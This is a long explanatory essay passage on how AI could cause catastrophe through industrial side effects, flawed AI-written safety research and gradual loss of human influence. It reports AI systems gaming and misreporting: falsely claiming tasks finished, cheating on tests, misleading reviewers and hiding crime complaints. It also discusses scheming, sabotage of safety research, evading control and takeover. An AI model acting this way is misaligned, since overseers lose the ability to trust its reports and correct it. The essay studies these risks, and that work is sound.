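Industrial growth can do damage even without an AI takeover, and it has already warmed the climate under human control. As with the gradual loss of human influence, AIs that only do what their owners knowingly want are not misaligned, but AIs that go against what people intend are, for example if they report false temperatures to a regulator so that they can keep building.

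As long as people could shut the factories down, they could prevent the worst of the damage, because waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But they would have to act in time. Waste heat would match today's greenhouse warming after about six doublings and become dangerous after nine. Those last three doublings would take about a century at 2% growth, but only three years at one doubling a year. For comparison, governments took 23 years to get from the UN climate convention of 1992 to the Paris Agreement.

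They would also be under pressure not to act. An outline of Binder's work in Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth?* lists competition as a reason restraint on growth is unstable, and adds that physical output matters for military power. A country that capped its industry might fall behind one that didn't. Growth could also lead to a takeover, since AIs that ran most of the world's factories would be hard to overrule.

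A limit agreed in advance wouldn't have to be strict. Capping waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight would allow about 60 times today's energy use and, by the formula above, would add about 0.7 °C. That would be a real harm on top of existing warming, but it wouldn't come close to making the planet unliveable. Further growth could take place in space.

If a takeover or a slower loss of influence left people unable to enforce such a limit, their safety would depend on whether the AIs cared about them or needed them. The same factories would then be far more dangerous, even if they produced no more heat.

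### Research on side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, illustrates side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. The robot is rewarded for moving the box, but its reward doesn't account for the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so the paper suggests penalising it for changing its surroundings. It also notes that a robot penalised for every change might try to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. One remedy is to penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done almost nothing.

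Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed this idea in 2018 by penalising an agent for cutting off situations that it could still have reached by doing nothing. They also showed that this comparison can lead an agent to undo its own useful work. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to cancel out its effect. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step avoids the problem.

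Alexander Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking came up earlier, and his colleagues proposed a related penalty:

Score = task reward − λ × average change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals

Here λ sets how cautious the agent is. The method was tested in 2020 in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can easily wreck living patterns while doing its task. With just one randomly generated extra goal, the agent avoided much of the damage and still finished its task.

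A penalty like this could help with an industrial AI, because it doesn't depend on the AI understanding or liking people. But developers would still have to get the AI to care about the penalty, which is the same difficulty Soares raises about concern for humans. The method also measures each agent's effects separately. If a hundred thousand AIs each ran one factory, the heat from any one of them would make almost no difference to the climate.

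## People acting on subtly flawed AI advice and research

An AI system that controls no factories or weapons can still cause a catastrophe if people rely on its flawed work. The crop-breeding AI described earlier only made recommendations, and farmers planted the vulnerable varieties themselves. Such a catastrophe can happen only if the work looks right, the people who check it miss the flaw, and something important depends on it.

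People usually find out about bad advice in time to limit the harm. A farmer whose wheat fails tells the neighbours, and engineers try a new design on a small bridge before a large one. The worst cases are decisions where the first clear sign of the mistake is the disaster. AI researchers worry most that a company will release an AI more powerful than any before it because other AI systems did the safety research and wrongly found it safe.

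The damage would then follow one of the other routes. For example, if the research leads people to wrongly certify an AI that wants power as safe, that AI may take over. The AI that did the research need not want power itself, and might no longer be running by then.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong

A leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a version in which each generation of AI works with human researchers to align the next. Together they estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the chance is low enough, the company deploys the new AI, which then helps align its successor.

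Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, assume that the first AI is not scheming and argue that the plan could still fail. Some research tasks have answers that experts can verify, such as whether a proof is valid. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and a safety assessment depends on at least two of these:

- Measuring alignment: researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply.
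- Combining evidence: ten studies look like ten reasons for confidence, but they may all depend on the same assumption.

Scientists normally recover from misjudgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an aether, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Being wrong for decades did little harm. A company that deploys a misaligned AI because of a mistaken assessment may get no chance to correct the mistake.

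Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human feedback tends to remove the errors that people notice and leave the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. AI systems can also produce research faster than people can check it carefully.

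### Three sources of flawed work

A flaw in an AI's work can be an honest error, the result of a learned habit of producing whatever evaluators approve, or deliberate sabotage. Suppose an AI has to find out whether a new model lies, and it reports no lies in 500 test questions. Any of the three causes could produce this same report. The AI might have unknowingly chosen questions on which the model had no reason to lie. It might have left out a few doubtful answers because clean results scored well in its training. Or it might have picked questions that would hide the lies because it wanted the company to release the new model.

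An AI that makes an honest error isn't misaligned. The resulting catastrophe still belongs here if the system that it wrongly certifies is.

The table shows how several defences would work against each source.

| Defence | Honest error | Habit of pleasing evaluators | Deliberate sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a more capable AI | Helps | May only make the work more convincing | Makes the sabotage harder to find |
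| Repeating the study with different methods and an unrelated AI | Helps | Helps, unless both AIs learned to please the same evaluators | Helps, unless the AIs cooperate |
| Rewarding AIs in training for admitting failure | Helps only if the AI suspects a problem | Removes a cause | Does little, because a saboteur can play along |
| Checking the AI for hidden goals | Does nothing | Does little, because there may be no hidden plan | Could expose it |
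| Planting known errors to test the reviewers | Helps | Helps less, because the AI's own flaws may be better hidden | Helps less, for the same reason |

The habit of pleasing evaluators is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the AI may have no plan to deceive anyone. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes it from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and reported that they had finished. If he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. He thinks this comes mainly from training that rewarded work for looking complete, and he doesn't regard it as sabotage.

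Greenblatt found that using a second copy of the AI as a reviewer helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that unfinished work was complete. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the AI cheated could achieve less than other runs and still look better to the reviewer.

These are one person's impressions, and he was deliberately using the models near the limit of their abilities. Developers found related behaviour when they tested newer models on impossible coding tasks. According to figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the problems he saw will be much smaller within a year, but he expects similar ones to persist on work that is very hard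 to check.

### Wentworth's argument

AI control research develops safety measures that should hold even if an AI tries to get around them. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that this work addresses only a small part of the danger. He accepts that researchers might sensibly put the chance of successful scheming by early human-level AI at 2% to 20%, but he thinks superintelligence is much more likely to kill everyone.

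In what he considers the most typical path to disaster, a company asks an early AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The company can't test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and its researchers have worked only on weaker systems. They believe the solution works, build the superintelligence and discover the mistake too late, if at all.

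Wentworth describes several ways sensible precautions could fail to prevent this. The researchers might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, and it might give them arguments with subtle holes, because an argument that convinces a particular group of people is easier to find than a real solution. Or someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, which would rule out sabotage, but the research could still be wrong.

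Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that this was a reasonable account of its limits, but he was not convinced that control should therefore get less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile, and he counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of the field. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had traced their disagreement to how likely early AIs are to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix, but that neither had argued this through.

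Another reader worked through Wentworth's story with numbers and reached the opposite conclusion, that control and alignment are both worth the money. The reader assumed a 10% risk from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, which gives humanity a 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% chance of surviving both. If a billion dollars spent on control cut the first risk to 5%, that chance would rise to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment cut the second risk to 98%, it would rise to 1.8%. But under these assumptions, alignment spending adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control spending does, which supports Wentworth's view of the priorities.

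The gap shrinks if superintelligence is less dangerous. If the risk from superintelligence were 20% and the money could halve either risk, spending it on control would add 4 percentage points to the chance of survival, and spending it on alignment would add 9. Wentworth's argument therefore relies heavily on his belief that superintelligence is extremely dangerous by default.

Wentworth expects the same AIs to solve long-standing puzzles in physics or biology and still produce slop, which some readers questioned. Where evaluators have predictable biases, work that appeals to those biases can score higher than good work, and training will then favour it. He points out that AI systems already do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming competitions, where answers are easy to check.

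Others thought he had set early AI too hard a task. One reply proposes building AIs that are trustworthy and competent enough to take over safety research, but not superintelligent. That is a smaller step, though people would still have to judge whether those AIs did honest work on open-ended problems. Another reply suggests that early AIs could produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. This may be easier, because one clear demonstration can reveal a danger, while a claim of safety has to cover everything that could go wrong.

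One participant in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a 2025 post by Joshua Clymer, argues that scheming is still the main difficulty. The participant thinks people mostly need to detect any AI that plans to work honestly until it gets to create its successor, and that they could then trust AIs with longer and longer tasks. This assumes that an AI without such a plan would do the research well, which Wentworth doubts.

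### How many flaws get past review

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a safety assessment uses 200 research conclusions, of which 2% are subtly wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. Any one conclusion then has a 2% × 20% = 0.4% chance of being wrong and getting through. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

One undetected flaw may not ruin a decision. If the decision depends on only ten of the conclusions, the chance that one of those is wrong and gets through is about 4%. Someone has to know which ten matter, though. A company could ask an AI to pick them, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, it would then be trusting the AI's judgement about which conclusions matter.

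A second review helps only as far as its blind spots differ from those of the first.

| Review of the 200 conclusions | Chance that at least one flaw survives |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 80% of flaws | 55% |
| A second reviewer who catches 80% of what the first missed | 15% |
| A second reviewer who catches half of what the first missed | 33% |
| A second reviewer with the same blind spots | 55% |

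Four reviewers with unrelated blind spots would bring the chance of missing a flaw below 1%, but four copies of one model might do no better than a single copy.

Training an AI to satisfy its reviewers could remove the flaws they notice and leave the others. In that case, only 0.4% of its conclusions would be wrong, but the reviewers would catch none of those, so the chance that at least one flaw survives in 200 conclusions would still be 55%. The reviewers would find nothing wrong and might well take this as a sign that the work was sound.

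Many conclusions can also share the same error. In the extreme case, all 200 depend on one assumption that has a 2% chance of being false, and the reviewers have a 20% chance of missing the mistake in every conclusion. The chance that any flaw survives falls to 0.4%, but if one does, all 200 conclusions are wrong. Shared errors therefore reduce the danger when a single flaw would be enough to cause a disaster, but increase it when people rely on many studies to confirm each other.

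Safety assessments often rely on different studies having unrelated errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing that a new AI is scheming. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss it, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. They also name sources of shared error, such as common training data and biases shared by human reviewers, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

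### People who followed bad guidance

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen (2026) searched three public databases of AI incidents for deaths and near-deaths. One of the five categories he found was hazardous guidance. The clearest cases were people who died after following directions from a navigation app. Most reports of chatbots and similar systems giving dangerous information described only what could have happened. An exception was an anecdotal report of a family who used an AI-written foraging guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and went to hospital.

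These cases show that people sometimes risk their lives by following a machine's guidance, but not how often, because the databases don't count the people who noticed a mistake and ignored the advice. The victims also aren't much like a safety team, whose job is to look for mistakes. But a safety team would have disadvantages of its own, such as pressure to get through a large volume of AI research quickly.

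### Open-ended research by AI agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

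They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about what to investigate. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

One criticism was that the agent working on data detection tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. A safety researcher who reasoned this way could run a few tests, find no deception, and conclude that the model was honest.

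But nobody was fooled. The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and their final reports cited a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because they had no good AI-written paper for comparison.

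They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so the flaws look more like honest error than a habit of pleasing evaluators. The study supports the part of Wentworth's story in which AIs do poor research on open-ended questions, but not the part in which the research looks convincing. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, whereas a team working on superintelligence would be judging answers to a problem nobody had solved. The study also covers only two papers. A repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

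### Safety research with a score

AI agents have done much better on safety problems where the results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to retrain small language models. Each team worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten failures, such as sycophancy, deception or power-seeking. The agents received scores on several tests but never saw the questions, and another test that they didn't know about checked whether the improvement carried over.

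It did for all ten failures, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure, and together they covered seven of the ten. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

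The experiment closest to a handover used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker AI can therefore do much of the work of fixing known faults in a stronger one. But the audit covers only the faults its designers thought to include, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways this kind of research could go wrong.

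They also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. These agents were trying to get a good score and didn't appear to be undermining the research. The true rate could be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating, and it may have missed some of its own.

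The two studies used the same model, so its general ability doesn't explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as an answer. This fits Wentworth's prediction that AIs will do worse on work that is hard to verify. A safety assessment needs both kinds of work, since someone has to decide whether good scores on today's tests mean that a more powerful AI is safe.

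### Handing over the research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes judging research from judging the process that produced it. People who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less reason to think this of an AI, so they have to check its paper more thoroughly. People who can check human research therefore may not be able to check an AI's.

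Even so, Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. Much of this research resembles ordinary science, which humans have a good record of evaluating. He would start with work that experiments or formal proofs can test, and use the results to develop better ways of judging the more conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, because these problems delay other uses of AI. He worries that the solutions could come too late, or that companies won't put enough time, money and staff into safety research.

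In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt considers AIs that do virtually all safety work and make the strategic decisions. Even if these AIs aren't scheming, he says, they must be honest and competent on confusing questions where nobody can check the answer. He would hand over to AIs no more capable than top human experts, because less capable AIs are easier for people to oversee. If they were good enough to begin with, they could improve their successors' judgement, and he guesses that they would then have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over competitors. But he says a rushed handover would be hugely risky.

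Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. He thinks the plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

A company could also limit the harm from a mistaken assessment by releasing a new AI in stages and keeping the ability to withdraw it. An ordinary defect would probably show up early, while few people depended on the AI. Staged release would protect much less against an AI that behaved well until nobody could withdraw it.

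## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose the ability to withdraw AI systems even if no company releases a dangerous model by mistake and no AI seizes power. Suppose a hospital lets software draw up its rotas, then its budget, and eventually decide which wards to close. Each change saves money and leaves fewer staff who know how to do the work. If most companies, ministries and armies did the same, people might keep all their official positions but have almost no influence over what happened.

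### Getting what you measure

The first half of *What failure looks like* begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Police can easily count reported crimes, for example, but not unreported ones. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps whatever raises a score, so Christiano expects it to help people much more with measurable goals than with what they really care about.

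For example, a city might use an AI system to reduce reported crime and make residents feel safe. At first the system does this by preventing burglaries. Later it finds easier ways, such as discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. Officials notice and start surveying residents about crime, but the system learns to get good survey answers.

Christiano thinks people could keep up with such problems for a while. But as the systems become more complex, correcting the problems becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people give that job to AI as well and train it on another measurable goal. By the time anyone attempts a major reform, millions of systems may be working against it.

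People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. For a time, they really would be getting richer, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. If investors tried to change the world with their profits, their advisers would convince them that they had succeeded. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

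Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, doubted that this situation would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. He wrote about the period before the takeover because he thought it was the last time people could change course. His account therefore treats the slow loss of influence mainly as a path to takeover.

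### Companies that trade with each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software firms sell an AI assistant that advises managers, and the managers soon let it run their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

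Few people complain at first, because the companies give their former workers generous retirement packages and sell everyone cheap goods. The low prices also protect the companies in court, since US judges decide competition cases mostly by whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are harmful, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

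Critch's story combines two mechanisms. The deaths are a side effect of industry, but people could have prevented them if they had kept control of the companies.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries then attract business with looser rules, and the stricter ones relax theirs or lose importance. The ending is always the same because competitive pressure drives the story, whichever company or country takes each step.

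Critch compares such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little. Critch thinks it is probably necessary both to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce competition between their owners.

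*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains why companies and governments would find it hard to reduce their dependence on AI. Once AI systems set the pace of business, a company needs more AI just to keep up, and human oversight mainly slows it down. Eventually people can't remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking a collapse, or from the armed forces without endangering the country.

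### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state. The paper argues that all three have served people fairly well because they depended on people. If AI systems can do what people do, this reason for serving people disappears.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives other companies a reason to produce it. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and their part in everyday business decisions, such as what to build and whom to buy from.

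Culture depends on people because ideas spread only if people pass them on. A belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children would therefore tend to die out with them. Once AI systems produce most writing, music and conversation, and human labour is no longer needed, a belief could spread widely even if it was bad for everyone who held it. AI systems could also learn to exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

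States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its citizens risks losing revenue, and it can't put down a revolt if its soldiers refuse to fire. If industry, administration and weapons were automated, these risks would be much smaller. Elected ministers might still be legally in charge, while AI systems advised on the laws, drafted them and carried them out.

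Losses in one area can then speed up losses in the others. As wages fall, the state depends less on workers and has less reason to protect their interests. A state that listens less to its citizens may also use AI to influence what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. And if people come to believe that leaving decisions to humans is irresponsible, they will support more automation.

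Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent and might even end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough.

### A state that no longer needs wages

A country with made-up figures shows how a government's incentives could change. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

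| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 300 | 30 |
| Tax on companies | 100 | 470 |
| Total revenue | 400 | 500 |
| Cost of a better school system | 40 | 40 |
| Extra tax if better schools raise wages by 20% | 60 | 6 |
| Tax on wages lost if a tenth of workers strike all year | 30 | 3 |

Before automation, better schools more than pay for themselves, so even a selfish government would want them. After automation, they cost 40 billion and bring in 6 billion. The government is richer and could easily afford them, but it no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

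Workers also lose their means of pressuring the government. The strike costs the state 7.5% of its revenue before automation, not counting lost company profits, and 0.6% afterwards. The companies that own the AI systems now provide 94% of revenue and can threaten to leave. Citizens can still vote, but to vote well they need reliable information about what the government is doing, and AI systems may provide most of it.

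Countries that live on oil money offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their reasons to do so. It compares states funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which has long used oil money to pay for subsidies and public jobs. But Saudi citizens have very little say in how their country is run, which shows that people can be comfortable without having influence.

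Norway earns a lot from oil too and remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people might keep their influence if they secured it early enough. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay tax on their wages. No existing state shows what would happen if the government needed hardly anyone's work or taxes.

### Owners and voters

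Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners. If they did earn wages, competition would probably push those wages down towards the cost of running an AI, because it is easy to make more AI systems. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

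Davidson concludes that a small group of people would become extremely rich and powerful, while humanity as a whole would keep control. This would be terrible for most people, but it differs from an outcome in which nobody is in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and note that the number doesn't show how influence is distributed. A world that a dozen owners controlled completely could get the same score as one in which everybody had a little influence.

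Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state to enforce them and matter more to people who have no other income. A pensioner who loses their pension may starve, whereas a worker can replace lost savings by earning more. He also doubted that formal ownership would keep bringing real control. British tax officials still collect money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it.

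Someone else in the discussion objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and the French Revolution gave later monarchs good reason to yield. If human owners lost power similarly, with AI systems winning some fights and the remaining owners surrendering, the process would look more like a takeover. The history shows that someone can keep a title for centuries after losing its power, but it is weaker evidence that people lose power without a struggle.

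Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may produce most of it, but people will decide what sells if they have most of the money. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will do visibly badly, so others will copy those who use it well. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces it has power over the buyers. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced it. Ownership would give the owners influence, but they might use it to sell whatever held people's attention, as many websites already do.

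### Advisers and coordination

According to Davidson, people with truthful superintelligent advisers would learn in time that they were losing control. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and he sees no reason they would let competition ruin them. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement.

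An adviser can tell people about a danger they can't escape on their own. For example, it might truthfully tell a citizen that the government needs drastic reform, but the citizen could do little unless millions of others acted too. Leaders also ignore good advisers or appoint bad ones.

A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* raised the problem of inequality. Rich people could afford faster and more numerous AI systems, and reckless people would let theirs act with less oversight. People who started out powerful and took the most risks would pull ahead. Another commenter agreed that AI representatives wouldn't solve the problem alone but thought the post underestimated how much they could help.

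How quickly reckless owners would pull ahead depends on how much they would gain by giving up oversight. If cautious and reckless owners start with equal wealth, and the cautious grow 8% richer each year while the reckless grow 10% richer, the cautious still have about 37% of the total after 30 years. If the rates are 10% and 30%, the cautious have less than 1%. Davidson says the case for gradual disempowerment needs an analysis of how strong such pressures would be, and nobody has provided one. A commenter on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

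People might also choose to ignore warnings from truthful AI systems. When Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument, he imagined about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. The companies' customers gain an advantage over their neighbours by using AI systems that sometimes pursue goals of their own. To justify this, people decide that the distant future doesn't matter, or that AI systems deserve to inherit the world. Most then buy AI systems that play down the danger, and they treat warnings from truthful ones as attacks on their status. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

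### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that moves towards catastrophe without resisting. He examines two such scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, one harmful change reinforces another, but little happens to slow the process. He would expect strikes, political movements and open conflict.

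Jedlička also expects people to act on what they think is coming. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to take their jobs might demand bans years before it could do the work. He thinks the resulting conflict could be more disruptive than the technology. He notes that societies have often redirected new technologies, but he offers these cases only as analogies and doesn't estimate how likely resistance to AI would be to succeed.

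In Christiano's story, people do resist, but popular movements for reform fail because nobody understands the problem well enough to push for the right changes, and countries that slow down fall behind. Resistance would also become less effective over time, as the strike in the example did.

This weakens another of Davidson's arguments, that most work on the problem can wait. He reasons that a gradual danger gives people time to study it and respond, with help from better AI, but this assumes they will still be able to respond. If people's influence depends on how much others need them, they should secure legal protections while they still have the power to insist on them.

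### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

Davidson believes the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. He can imagine all of humanity losing control even if developers have solved technical alignment, but he guesses this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since the AI might make better decisions than people do and give them more effective control over their situation.

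Critch's story attracted a similar objection. A company whose AI was faithful to its shareholders could automate completely, join the production web and work just as efficiently as its competitors, so it is hard to see why it would spend its resources on something that killed the shareholders. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that the problem would disappear if AI systems were corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them, but the post argued that even complete technical success would not be enough.

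Kulveit argues that disempowerment could happen even if every AI did what its developer wanted and resolved conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. In his example, if a government's AI systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. If they served the state as an institution, they could carry on its business with no person in charge, while officials approved whatever the systems proposed.

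Another co-author added that people may knowingly give up control for a short-term gain. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. If enough rulers did this, the others would have to do the same to keep up. Davidson replied that such a ruler could instead hand over to an AI that represented human interests.

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. An AI that hides complaints to keep crime figures low is misaligned because nobody intended it to do that, so Christiano's story is a misaligned AI catastrophe. Kulveit's example isn't, because the systems do what the institution wants and better alignment research wouldn't help.

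In an intermediate case, developers might know how to build aligned AI, but it costs more or performs worse, so competition pushes companies to use misaligned systems anyway. Both alignment research and limits on competition would help, since research could make aligned systems cheaper and limits could reduce the disadvantage of using them.

Davidson questions whether moderately misaligned AI would stay that way for long. He argues that companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and that these systems would either make progress or secretly sabotage the work. Sabotage would make them a much more familiar kind of threat. He admits a third possibility, that the systems would do only what earned them a good score and neither help nor interfere. He thinks people would probably notice this, although the previous section's examples of plausible but flawed research suggest they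 might not.

### An economic model

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) expresses the loss of economic power as a formula. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. In words:

Human economic power = wages paid to humans ÷ income from all labour, human and AGI

The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI labour grows, so human economic power falls towards zero. If wages halved with every fixed increase in AGI labour, for example, ten such increases would leave less than a thousandth of the original wage.

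This result follows from the model's assumption about wages, which isn't based on measurements. The formula also counts only income from work, so it assigns no economic power to a billionaire who lives on dividends. It therefore omits the income that Davidson's objection depends on. In the model, power passes to whoever controls production by AGI, which supports Davidson's prediction of a few powerful owners better than the prediction that everyone loses control.

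### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used Claude to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, so that the researchers didn't have to read the conversations themselves.

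One model removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's view of reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over personal decisions or actions. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "severe" would count as correct even if the human rating was "moderate".

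| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of a distorted view of reality | 0.076% |
| User seems to have adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| User seems to have acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

The severe risks are rare, but assistants have so many users that these risks would still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

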